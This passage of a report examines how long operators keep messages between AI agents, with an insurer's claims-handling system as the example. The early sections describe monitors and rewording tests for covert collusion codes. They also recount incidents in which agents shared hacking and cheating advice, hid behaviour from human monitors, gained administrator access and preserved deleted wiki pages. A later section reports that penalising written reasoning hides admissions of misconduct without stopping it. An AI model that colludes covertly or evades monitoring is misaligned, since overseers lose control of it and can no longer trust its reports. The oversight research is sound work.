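3. It breaks the state down into a small number of features and looks for ones that are rare or absent in innocent exchanges.

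Kaur and colleagues score the monitor on how well it ranks exchanges by suspicion. A score of 1 means that every collusive exchange ranks above every innocent one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitor averaged 0.993 when both agents ran on the same family of models and 0.854 when they ran on different families. For agents of the same family, each check alone averaged between 0.76 and 0.81. In auctions with up to 100 bidders, all running on one small model, the monitor's score stayed at or above 0.917.

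A check with a high ranking score can still raise many false alarms. Kaur and colleagues set each check's threshold so that 5% of innocent exchanges exceed it. If the insurer's 10,000 daily messages were all numerical and innocent, about 500 would fail the first check. The strictest alarm goes off only when an exchange fails all three checks. If the checks were independent, innocent messages would trigger it about once a day, but the first and third examine the same stored states, so the real number would probably be higher.

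The experiment also made detection easier than it might be in practice. The models were small, and the receiver had instructions to expect a private signal and work out the strategic intent. The positive cases included collusion in plain text, so the scores do not measure detection of numerical messages alone. The test shows that a monitor can recognise this kind of attack, but not that agents would develop one by themselves.

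This method requires an operator to keep the sender's and receiver's numerical states, the receiver's scores for its possible actions, and the identifier that links them to what the receiver did. Liu puts the size of one state at more than 40,000 bits, or about 5 KB. At that size, storing four states per exchange would take 200 MB a day at the insurer, ten times as much as its text messages. If the harness discards the states, the insurer can recompute them only if it kept the complete inputs and still has the same model. The second check also requires a matched run, so the insurer would have to repeat the medical review without the suspicious message, which again requires the full context.

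### Comparing a partner with an outsider

A code hidden in ordinary words needs a different test. Denamganaï looks at how the recipient reacts. If the code depends on a message's exact wording, rewording the message without changing its meaning should change how the intended partner acts, but not how an uninvolved agent in the same position acts.

The experiment simulated a market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same DeepSeek model, over ten trading hours. In some markets, one seller used the first letter of its message to tell its partner whether to hold or lower its price. Afterwards, Denamganaï took the prompts that the partner had received, reworded the seller's message and reran the model on them. The outsider was a fresh copy of the same model that got the same prompts without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.

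Each reply counted as lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the price. The effect of the rewording on an agent is half the sum of the differences in how often it gives each reply:

change = ½ × Σ |share with original wording − share with new wording|

Suppose the partner holds its price in 90% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 10%, and rewording the message changes these shares to 40% and 60%. The change is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the outsider's replies change by 0.05, the difference between the two changes is 0.45. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that occurs by chance when an agent answers an identical message twice.

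| Markets | Gap between partner and outsider |
|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.59 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 |
| Code, with a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 |
| Three conditions without a code | −0.10 to −0.01 |

The 95% intervals were all above 0.29 with a code, and none went above 0.10 without one. Monitors that only read messages did much worse. One that read the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, including those where the seller stated its intention openly. Another that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets that had no collusion.

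These gaps are averages over 40 sampled turns from ten markets per condition. They separate the conditions well but do not show how often the test would wrongly flag an individual pair of agents as colluding, which an insurer would need to know before acting on a result. The test also assumes that the colluding agents do not know about it. It cannot detect a code that depends on what a message means, or coordination that comes from shared incentives. If the convention came from the model's training, the outsider would probably have learned it too, since it is a copy of the same model, and the gap would shrink.

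To run the test, the operator needs access to the same model and has to keep the complete prompts, not just the messages, with the private parts marked so that it can remove them for the outsider. This means keeping more private information, because the prompt for a medical review contains the claim and the hospital's letter as well as the intake agent's message. An insurer that deletes prompts after 30 days has to run the test within that time. It could not run the test on instructions that OpenAI has encrypted, because the test involves rewording messages and the insurer cannot read these.

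### Messages that are hard to read, and admissions that disappear

Investigators may keep a message and still not understand it. The first message on the main board in the Hugging Face case was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. Its author wanted ideas for exploiting a software bug whose output no other part of the program used. The investigators found the board's entries hard to interpret without a lot of context, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that messages in the Emergence simulations of AI agents were also hard to understand.

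AI can help read the transcripts, but it can be expensive and its summaries can mislead. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analysis agent described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. An operator that keeps messages for an investigation should also keep the context needed to understand them, such as each agent's task and the software it was working on.

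Operators can also make their records less informative by penalising agents for what they write. Google found in its October 2026 report on the Gemini 4 Argon model that penalising written reasoning can remove admissions of misconduct from the reasoning without stopping the misconduct.

That finding concerns reasoning, and the effect may differ for messages between agents. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring similarly pressures agents to communicate in secret codes if the overseer's limits conflict with their goals. If the medical-review agent writes that it skipped the hospital's letter, the insurer should penalise it for skipping the letter, which the tool log shows, and not for admitting it. Otherwise agents may stop mentioning skipped letters, and even a complete message archive would not reveal them.

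### Known cases of collusion and deleted messages

Neither of the two best-documented cases of collusion between agents depended on deleting messages. Wijk and colleagues searched the Hugging Face transcripts for attempts to delete or change entries on the main message board and found some, but none that succeeded. They consider it unlikely that agents materially altered the board but cannot rule it out, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it.

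On DSEwiki, the agents tried to make their messages last. Nolan writes that they used the wiki for about two months to share advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies, according to a Reuters article carried by Euronext. Willison dates this to 19 June and writes that the agents gave the copies names beginning with ZZZ because they had noticed that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order. Agents that run for a limited time and do not remember each other need messages that outlast them, so an obscure place to write is more useful for this kind of collusion than a deletion timer.

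The closest known case of collusion through messages that no longer exist came before the Hugging Face attack. In June, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store without permission, and one had gained administrator access to the store. On 6 July, while dealing with the security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, and the switch erased the messages. Nothing suggests that the agents had planned on this. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent discovers the messages and describes others using them to help each other. For the rest, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

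These investigations have found no clear case in which agents colluded through messages and hid them by deleting them or letting a timer delete them. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because successful concealment would leave investigators little to find.

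## What the law requires to be kept and to be deleted

The insurer cannot freely choose a retention period. Some laws require companies to keep records of what their systems did, others require them to delete personal data, and a lawsuit can suspend deletion. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, so applying them to messages between agents takes some interpretation.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

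The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and safety-critical AI in products such as medical devices. *Article 12* requires developers to build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs under its control, and according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company that uses the system must do the same. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

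The Act's term for the developer is "provider", and the provider may be a different company from the one that runs the model. An insurer that builds a three-agent system and puts it into service under its own name is both the system's provider and its user under the Act. If the system is high-risk, the insurer also needs a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. If the supplier encrypts the agents' instructions, as OpenAI does in Codex, the insurer could use that agreement to demand them in readable form.

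Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires. For many insurers, that law may therefore determine how long they keep the logs.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

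A system already in service on the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An insurer that launches a high-risk system in 2026 might therefore have no logging duty in 2028. The exemption may not last long, because companies often replace the model behind their agents, and a regulator could treat a new model as a significant change.

### Whether a message is an event

*Article 12* requires logs of "events" and does not mention messages. It covers events relevant to recognising when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to the developer's monitoring after release, and to the user company's monitoring of daily operation.

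The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Lawmakers required logs to include the content of inputs only for these systems. This supports a narrow reading, under which the insurer could log that the intake agent sent an assignment at 09:14 and leave out the text.

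But such a log might not serve the three purposes. If the intake agent sometimes turns 3 March into 3 May, nobody could spot the problem from senders and times alone. On the most plausible reading, an operator does not have to keep every message word for word, but it has to log the steps that shape a decision in enough detail to reveal the errors that make the system risky. For the assignment, a field containing the surgery date might be enough.

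No authority has settled the point. The amended Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidelines on the logging articles. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave this question to later guidance. They also note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

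### Whether claims handling is high-risk

The insurer may not have to keep these logs. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, but the European Commission places the management of health-insurance claims outside that category. The Commission reasons that a claims system determines whether a claim is valid under the policy, or how much to pay, and does not assess the customer's risk. It accepts that the result may affect what the customer gets from the insurance.

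This would exempt the intake, medical-review and payment agents, even though a wrong refusal could leave someone without treatment. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation.

A new use could also change the classification. Suppose the insurer adds a pricing agent that reads the medical-review agent's notes and sets next year's premium. The Commission treats coordinating agents as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so the insurer could not avoid the rules by splitting the work between agents. The claims agents would stay outside the high-risk category only if they were separable and did not contribute to the pricing decision. The system would still be high-risk if an employee approved each premium.

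### Limits in the GDPR

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the insurer to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the insurer has to choose one and be able to justify it. Saying that the messages might be useful one day would be a weak justification for keeping diagnoses.

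Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when a company no longer needs the data. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse to erase data that it needs to meet an obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. These exceptions cover only the data needed for those purposes, so an insurer that needs the surgery date for a dispute cannot use that need to justify keeping a remark about the claimant's sister.

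The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than their opposite aims suggest. The European Union's amending regulation confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Once the logging duty applies, it will be an obligation under EU law, and the GDPR allows erasure to be refused for that reason. The insurer would keep records of the required events for six months but would still have to leave out personal details that the log doesn't need.

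If claims handling is not high-risk, the insurer cannot use the six-month minimum to justify keeping anything and has to rely on its own needs, such as defending its refusals. Keeping too much is also the greater legal risk, because the maximum fine is higher. Breaking the GDPR's basic principles carries a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaking the AI Act's logging duties. For large companies, the higher figure applies in each case.

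The GDPR can also require the insurer to keep data. Under Article 18, a claimant can demand that the insurer keep data it no longer needs if the claimant needs them for a legal claim. The claimant can also request a copy of personal data in the agents' messages under Article 15, but neither right helps once a timer has deleted the messages.

### Hashes of deleted messages

If a message contains personal data, deleting it but keeping its hash may not satisfy the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, released draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. In the Board's view, a hash of personal data generally remains personal data, because anyone who has or can guess the original text can link the hash to the person.

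Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing does not change this while the insurer has both the text and the number. Once the insurer has erased both, hardly anyone could connect the hash to the claimant. The Board accepts that erasing the information behind a stored value can make it anonymous in practice.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them, because the answer can depend on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the person. A hash of one message about a named claim would therefore probably be personal data for the insurer, which has the claim file. The root of a Merkle tree over a day's 10,000 messages would probably not be personal data for the hospital that stores it. The insurer should set a separate retention period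 for hashes of individual messages and avoid publishing them on a blockchain, where it could not delete them.

### Disappearing messages in US law

US law has no general retention period for business messages. A company may usually delete them on a routine schedule until it reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation. It then has to place a legal hold on anything that may be relevant.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic information that it should have preserved. The court can act only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and other sources cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company, only if the company intended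 to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store. Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee had turned history on. Google left that setting in place during the lawsuit and let each employee decide which chats to preserve. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to subvert the exchange of evidence. At the trial, he told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic on 11 December 2023. The jurors had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

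On 26 January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department announced that their preservation letters, merger-review requests and subpoenas would explicitly cover collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging. The agencies maintained that companies already had to preserve such messages, so the change mainly removes an excuse for not doing so. They also warned that failing to preserve them could lead to obstruction of justice charges. The notice does not forbid deletion timers or require a company that faces no investigation to keep anything.

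The rules are stricter in finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, whether or not anyone expects a dispute. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties totaling more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms whose employees had discussed business in text messages and apps that the firms did not archive. Failing to keep the messages was itself the violation, so the SEC did not have to prove that they concealed anything.

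### Messages that no human wrote

Rule 37(e) covers "electronically stored information" and makes no exception for text that a program wrote. If the insurer expects a lawsuit over the physiotherapy, its legal hold should include the agents' messages, transcripts and memory files. Suspending the deletion timer may not be enough if an agent can delete files itself. A court would probably ask why the insurer had not removed that permission, although an agent's decision to delete files would do little to prove that the insurer intended to destroy evidence.

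The SEC's rule applies to the broker's communications, including internal ones, regardless of who or what composed them. A message in which one of a broker's agents tells another to sell shares fits that wording well. Numerical states passed between models are a harder case, because a regulator might dispute whether they are communications.

The rule closest to the insurer's situation is the US Labor Department's claims regulation for employer health plans. Someone whose claim is refused can request all records "generated in the course of making the benefit determination", even those that did not influence the result. The messages between the intake and medical-review agents match this description. Claimants have at least 180 days to appeal, so a plan that deletes the messages after 30 days may no longer have them for most of that period.

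An operator that never stores messages may still face such demands. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site's servers held data about user requests in working memory but did not save them. A federal court in California treated these short-lived data as electronically stored information and ordered the operators to start saving them. The court did not punish the operators for not saving the data earlier. A court could make a similar order against an operator whose harness discards its agents' messages.

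### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep a large amount of text it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. OpenAI's routine deletion, usually within 30 days of a user's request, would then destroy evidence of copying.

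On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI objected that the news organisations were speculating about who deleted conversations, that complying would be a heavy burden, and that the order would make it break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June.

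On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, 136 days after the order. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order, and to keep preserving logs from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. In a separate dispute over access to evidence, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

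The preservation order applied to output logs, which contain text written by a model, and it covered OpenAI's API, through which operators run agents. An operator that sent messages through the API on 10 May 2025 would normally have expected OpenAI to delete its copies around 9 June. OpenAI kept them, although the operator was not a party to the lawsuit and may not have known about it. OpenAI told customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them because it had no stored logs of theirs to preserve.

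An order like this creates a problem for European data, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law. A US court order does not qualify by itself. OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims and show that it needed the specific data. That is hard to show for every conversation that millions of people deleted, since most of them had probably never asked for a news article.

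### Incident-reporting deadlines

Some AI laws require companies to report incidents quickly, but the deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, however long ago it happened.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
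| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Generally 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident |

The insurer does not develop frontier models, so the two state laws do not apply to it. If its system were high-risk, Article 26 would require it to inform the developer and the authorities of any serious incident immediately after identifying it.

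A company can meet any of the three deadlines only if it can find the incident and establish roughly what happened. SB 53's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Evidence of this is likely to be in transcripts and messages between agents, but SB 53 does not require developers to keep those records for any particular time. A developer that deletes them after a week may never discover the incident, in which case the 15 days for reporting it never begin. Developers that keep careful records are therefore more likely to have to report.

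Under SB 53, an initial report is brief and includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. A developer can send this report long before it understands the cause, but it has to stop its deletion timers at once if it wants to find the cause later. With 30-day retention, a developer that waited until the fifteenth day would lose half of the records that existed on the day of discovery.

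### The insurer's messages

If the insurer is a private company in the EU and its agents only handle claims, it has no AI Act duty to keep their messages under the Commission's draft. The GDPR and the risk of disputes then determine most of what it keeps and deletes.

| Message | What the insurer should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment with the surgery date, for a refused claim | Keep until the time for a challenge has passed | Defence of legal claims |
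| The same message, for a claim paid in full | Delete soon after payment | Little prospect of a dispute |
| Remark about the claimant's sister | Remove at once | No purpose |
| Confirmation of a transfer | Delete soon, but keep the payment record | The payment record is enough |
| Any message relevant to the July complaint | Keep until the dispute ends | Legal claims; a legal hold in a US case |

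If the insurer refuses one claim in ten, about 1,000 of its 10,000 daily messages concern refused claims. Keeping only those for three years means storing about 1.1 million messages, instead of the 11 million it would store by keeping everything. National law sets the time limits for lawsuits, but the GDPR does not automatically allow the insurer to keep every message for the full limit. The insurer should therefore be able to explain why it needs the ones it keeps.

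The duties conflict most directly when a message contains both evidence and irrelevant personal data. If the sister asks for erasure after the July complaint, the GDPR favours removing the remark about her, but in a US lawsuit, editing a message under legal hold could look like tampering. The insurer could keep the original with strict access limits and black out the remark in the copies it hands over, though a European regulator might still ask why the original has to include it.

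Until someone complains, the law may not require the insurer to keep any of the evidence. Deleting the assignment after 30 days probably breaks no general rule, because the insurer has no particular reason to expect a dispute with this claimant.

Even six months might be too short if the period starts when the message is sent. Suppose the insurer ran a US employer health plan and refused the claim on 31 March. The claimant could appeal until at least 27 September, but a 183-day timer started on 10 March would delete the assignment on 9 September. The insurer would need to count from the refusal instead.

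## Retention designs that serve both privacy and oversight

With a single deletion timer, the store keeps the surgery date and a remark about the claimant's sister for the same length of time, and everyone with access can read both until the timer runs out. An operator can instead choose which parts of a message to store, who can read them and how long to keep each part.

### Redaction before storage

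A redactor replaces names, passwords and similar details with placeholders before the harness writes a message to disk. Anyone with access to the log can read the rest. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) places the redactor just before the call to the model, so the provider, the logs and the tracing service all receive the same placeholders, such as PERSON_1. The operator's software can put the real values back into the answer. A redactor on the network can cover several harnesses, but *SlotGuard* (2026) notes that such a redactor receives only finished requests, without the structure that separates a tool's output from other text.

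*Soei* (2026) found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of 45 software-development sessions. Only 44 were human prompts, and the rest were agents' messages (654) and tool commands (628). When a filter ran before storage, the log contained no such strings.

Names are much harder for redactors to catch than passwords. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested redactors on criminal case files. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, and a tool that used GPT-5.4 missed at least one in 22.8%. Redactors also remove too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined mathematics tutoring chats and found that 65% of the redacted messages had lost something that was not personal data, while 201 other messages still contained personal data.

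In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on the same records. They simulated agents processing customer data and introduced 210 faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program read a version of each trace and proposed a repair, and the researchers reran the job to see whether the repair corrected the output. Another program tried to identify the customer from 32 candidates.

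| Version of the trace | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer identified, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 210 | 65 |
| Redacted by pattern matching | 140 | 225 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Results of comparisons | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, new for each run | 210 | 0 |

Redaction made the customer easier to single out. The complete traces exposed the right customer every time, but they often also contained other customers' names, which produced ties. The redactor removed those other names but left an encoded email address that identified the right customer.

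The last two versions did better because they preserved the relationship between the records and the requested customer. A comparison result might show that none of the records belong to that customer. Pseudonyms let the reader make the comparison, since the same person has the same token throughout a run. A separately written diagnostic program succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty runs with comparison results and in all 42 with pseudonyms, which suggests that pseudonyms work better for questions nobody planned for.

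The zeros apply only to identifiers in the formats Xu and colleagues chose. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify 97 of the 240 customers in every version. Removing the counts from the version with comparison results stopped this attack, and the original program still repaired every fault.

Redacted text can support reconstruction, but it is weak evidence of responsibility. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, points out that an auditor cannot tell what a redactor removed. Oswal proposes hashing the full content before redacting it.

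### Long-lived metadata with short-lived content

With this design, the insurer deletes a message's text after 30 days but keeps its sender, recipient, time and claim number. Staff with access to the log can still tell who assigned the work and when, but can't read the assignment. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, metadata alone revealed none of the 60 faults that involved another customer's records.

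Operators can preserve more by deciding field by field what to log. Oswal sorts the fields of each action into three groups. The log keeps harmless fields in full and a reduced version of identifying fields that a rule needs. The remaining fields only contribute to the hash. For example, a rule against emailing outsiders needs the recipient's domain but not the full address. Of the 19 fields in Oswal's own set of rules, 11 are kept in full, six are reduced, and two, an email subject and a payment memo, never leave the customer's system.

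Attempts to remove sensitive details from a field can fail without anyone noticing. Oswal's first rule for file paths removed segments made up only of numbers, but left `patient-record-778812` intact because it also contained letters. The repaired rule drops the last part of every path. Even accurate metadata can be sensitive. If the medical-review agent queries a cancer database, the database's name suggests the diagnosis.

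A system can delete text from a tamper-evident log without breaking the log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row's hash covers a hash of the content instead of the content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the content, keeps the row and adds a record of the clearing to the hash chain, which can still be verified.

### A salted hash of deleted content

A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but anyone who can guess a short message can confirm the guess in the same way. Suppose the intake agent always writes messages in the form "Claim 48213: knee surgery 3 March, 8 sessions". A thief who has the hash and the claim number might try 1,000 operations, 365 dates and 30 possible numbers of sessions:

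1,000 × 365 × 30 = 10.95 million guesses

According to *Multi-Factor Credential Hashing for Asymmetric Brute-Force Attack Resistance* (2023), modern hardware can compute trillions of SHA-256 hashes per second. At one trillion per second, the thief would need about 11 microseconds. A program a million times slower would need about 11 seconds.

A salt prevents this. It is a random value, for example 32 bytes long, that the harness combines with the message before hashing:

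stored value = H(salt, message)

The thief cannot test a guess without the salt. *Authentication as a service* (2018) explains that each password needs its own salt because an attacker could otherwise compute one table of guesses and compare it with every stored hash. Each message needs its own salt for the same reason. Password systems usually store the salt next to the hash, which defeats precomputed tables, but a thief who steals both can still test guesses. The insurer should therefore store the salts separately from the hashes.

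Oswal's hashes have no salt, so any auditor with a candidate text can check it against them. A thief who obtains the log can do the same, and can rule out many guesses because the log also records the content's size.

Anyone who can use a salt to check a copy of a message can also use it to test guesses about what the message said. Destroying the salt prevents both. The salt is therefore best held by someone who already has the text. The insurer could give a claimant the messages about a refused claim along with their salts, then delete its own copies of both and keep only the hashes. The claimant could later prove that the messages were genuine, while anyone who stole the insurer's records would get only the hashes.

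The European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines treat an unsalted hash as generally too weak for a public blockchain.

### Sealed storage with a split key

The insurer can also keep the full text encrypted and split the decryption key among itself, an outside auditor and a patients' ombudsman, so that any two of them can open a message together but none can open it alone.

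The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a straight line:

share(x) = key + slope × x

Suppose the key is 1,234 and the randomly chosen slope is 50. The insurer gets share(1) = 1,284, the auditor gets share(2) = 1,334, and the ombudsman gets share(3) = 1,384. The insurer and the auditor can subtract their shares to find the slope, 50, and then calculate the key as 1,284 − 50 = 1,234. One share alone isn't enough to work out the slope or the key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing.

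An insurer that creates the key before splitting it can keep a complete copy. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly, so that nobody has the whole private key. The harness needs only the public key to seal messages. Each claim should also have its own key, sealed with the shared public key, so that opening one claim does not open the others.

This design preserves everything needed for reconstruction, and if outsiders hold the hashes, it also provides good evidence of responsibility. It does not allow routine searches for patterns across claims. Two holders could also collude, or a court could order both to cooperate. A public record of openings would make it harder to open records secretly. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, records recovery attempts in a log that anyone can audit. But its log contains usernames, which may be sensitive, so the insurer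 should use random case numbers instead.

If each of the three holders independently has a 6% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that thieves get at least two shares is about 1%. But a thief who steals the sealed messages from the insurer may find the insurer's share on the same network. The thief then needs only one of the other two shares, and the chance of getting at least one is 11.6%. The insurer should keep its share well away from the messages.

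### An incident trigger

Another option is to keep the short timer but suspend it for messages involved in a complaint, a monitor's alarm or a staff report. The people who normally have access can still read those messages. This preserves the remaining messages in full as evidence, but it cannot recover any already deleted.

Under the earlier assumption of a 45-day average delay, a 30-day timer would have deleted the key message in about half of all incidents before the trigger fired. The timer would also delete the early messages in long-running problems. If a problem lasts 60 days, about as long as OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a trigger on the last day saves only the messages from the last 30 days, so investigators would see how the agents used their arrangement but not how they came to it.

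The hold must be narrow, or the insurer will rarely delete messages on schedule. If every alarm suspends all deletion, and there is one alarm a month that takes a month to investigate, the insurer never deletes anything. Suppose instead that an alarm suspends deletion only for the claim that raised it, and that 1% of the 250 daily claims raise a false alarm that takes 60 days to clear. The insurer then holds about 6,000 extra messages at any time.

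The insurer should not be the only party able to trigger a hold on deletion, because it may prefer not to investigate. A claimant's complaint should start a hold automatically, and the hold has to cover every copy the insurer controls.

### Random samples

The insurer could delete most messages after 30 days but keep those from 5% of claims for a year, readable only by its audit staff. It should sample whole claims because, if it sampled messages independently at the same rate, an assignment and the refusal that followed would both survive only 0.25% of the time.

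After a year, the sample would contain about 4,560 claims and 182,500 messages. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one affected claim. It has only a 5% chance of including a particular claimant's refusal. Samples are therefore useful for measuring how often agents fail and for deterring misconduct, but they rarely settle an individual complaint.

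Samples are also poor at revealing subtle collusion. In the earlier example of a phrase that appears in 2% of claims, an analyst needed 400 claims that contained it. With a 5% sample, collecting that many would take about 1,600 days.

An operator could cheat by choosing harmless claims for the sample. To prevent this, the insurer can generate a secret number, give its hash to the auditor in advance, and keep every claim for which H(secret, claim number) falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. Once the insurer reveals the secret, the auditor can check the selection. Agents cannot predict which claims will be kept without the secret.

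### Aggregate findings from Clio and its successors

An operator can have a model read the messages and then keep only statistics about them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic did this for conversations with its chatbot:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out personal details.
2. A program groups similar answers and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
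3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
4. Another model removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Clio sorts conversations into groups and shows analysts only the groups. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have shown.

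Aggregates can't be used to reconstruct a single case, and they can be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic has let three outside research groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that badly worded questions can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. For example, if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none.

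Clio also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew a few facts about the target, and recovered the target's disease in up to 65% of cases with near-perfect precision. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the rate was 26% among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

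Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that such an attack is possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the study's questions or dates and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the published groups and could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design.

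Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a service with enormous traffic but weaker for the insurer, which handles only about 7,500 claims a month. That is close to the size at which the attack succeeded 8% of the time, and the insurer's agents read text written by claimants and hospitals. The insurer should therefore keep its group descriptions internal.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced Clio's informal protection with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the result. For any set of possible results E:

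P(result in E, with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E, without it) + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding or removing one conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Urania adds random noise when it forms groups, measures their sizes and counts keywords. The model that writes the group descriptions receives only the most common keywords, never the conversations. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) continues this approach with a method called DP-SPIN.

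The guarantee covers one record, so the insurer would have to treat a whole claim as a record. If it treated each of a claim's forty messages as a separate record, the limit for the claimant would be e^(40ε), which is practically no protection. The guarantee also prevents the analysis from reliably revealing a single rogue claim, so the analysis cannot replace individual alarms.

### The expiring message in the IETF draft

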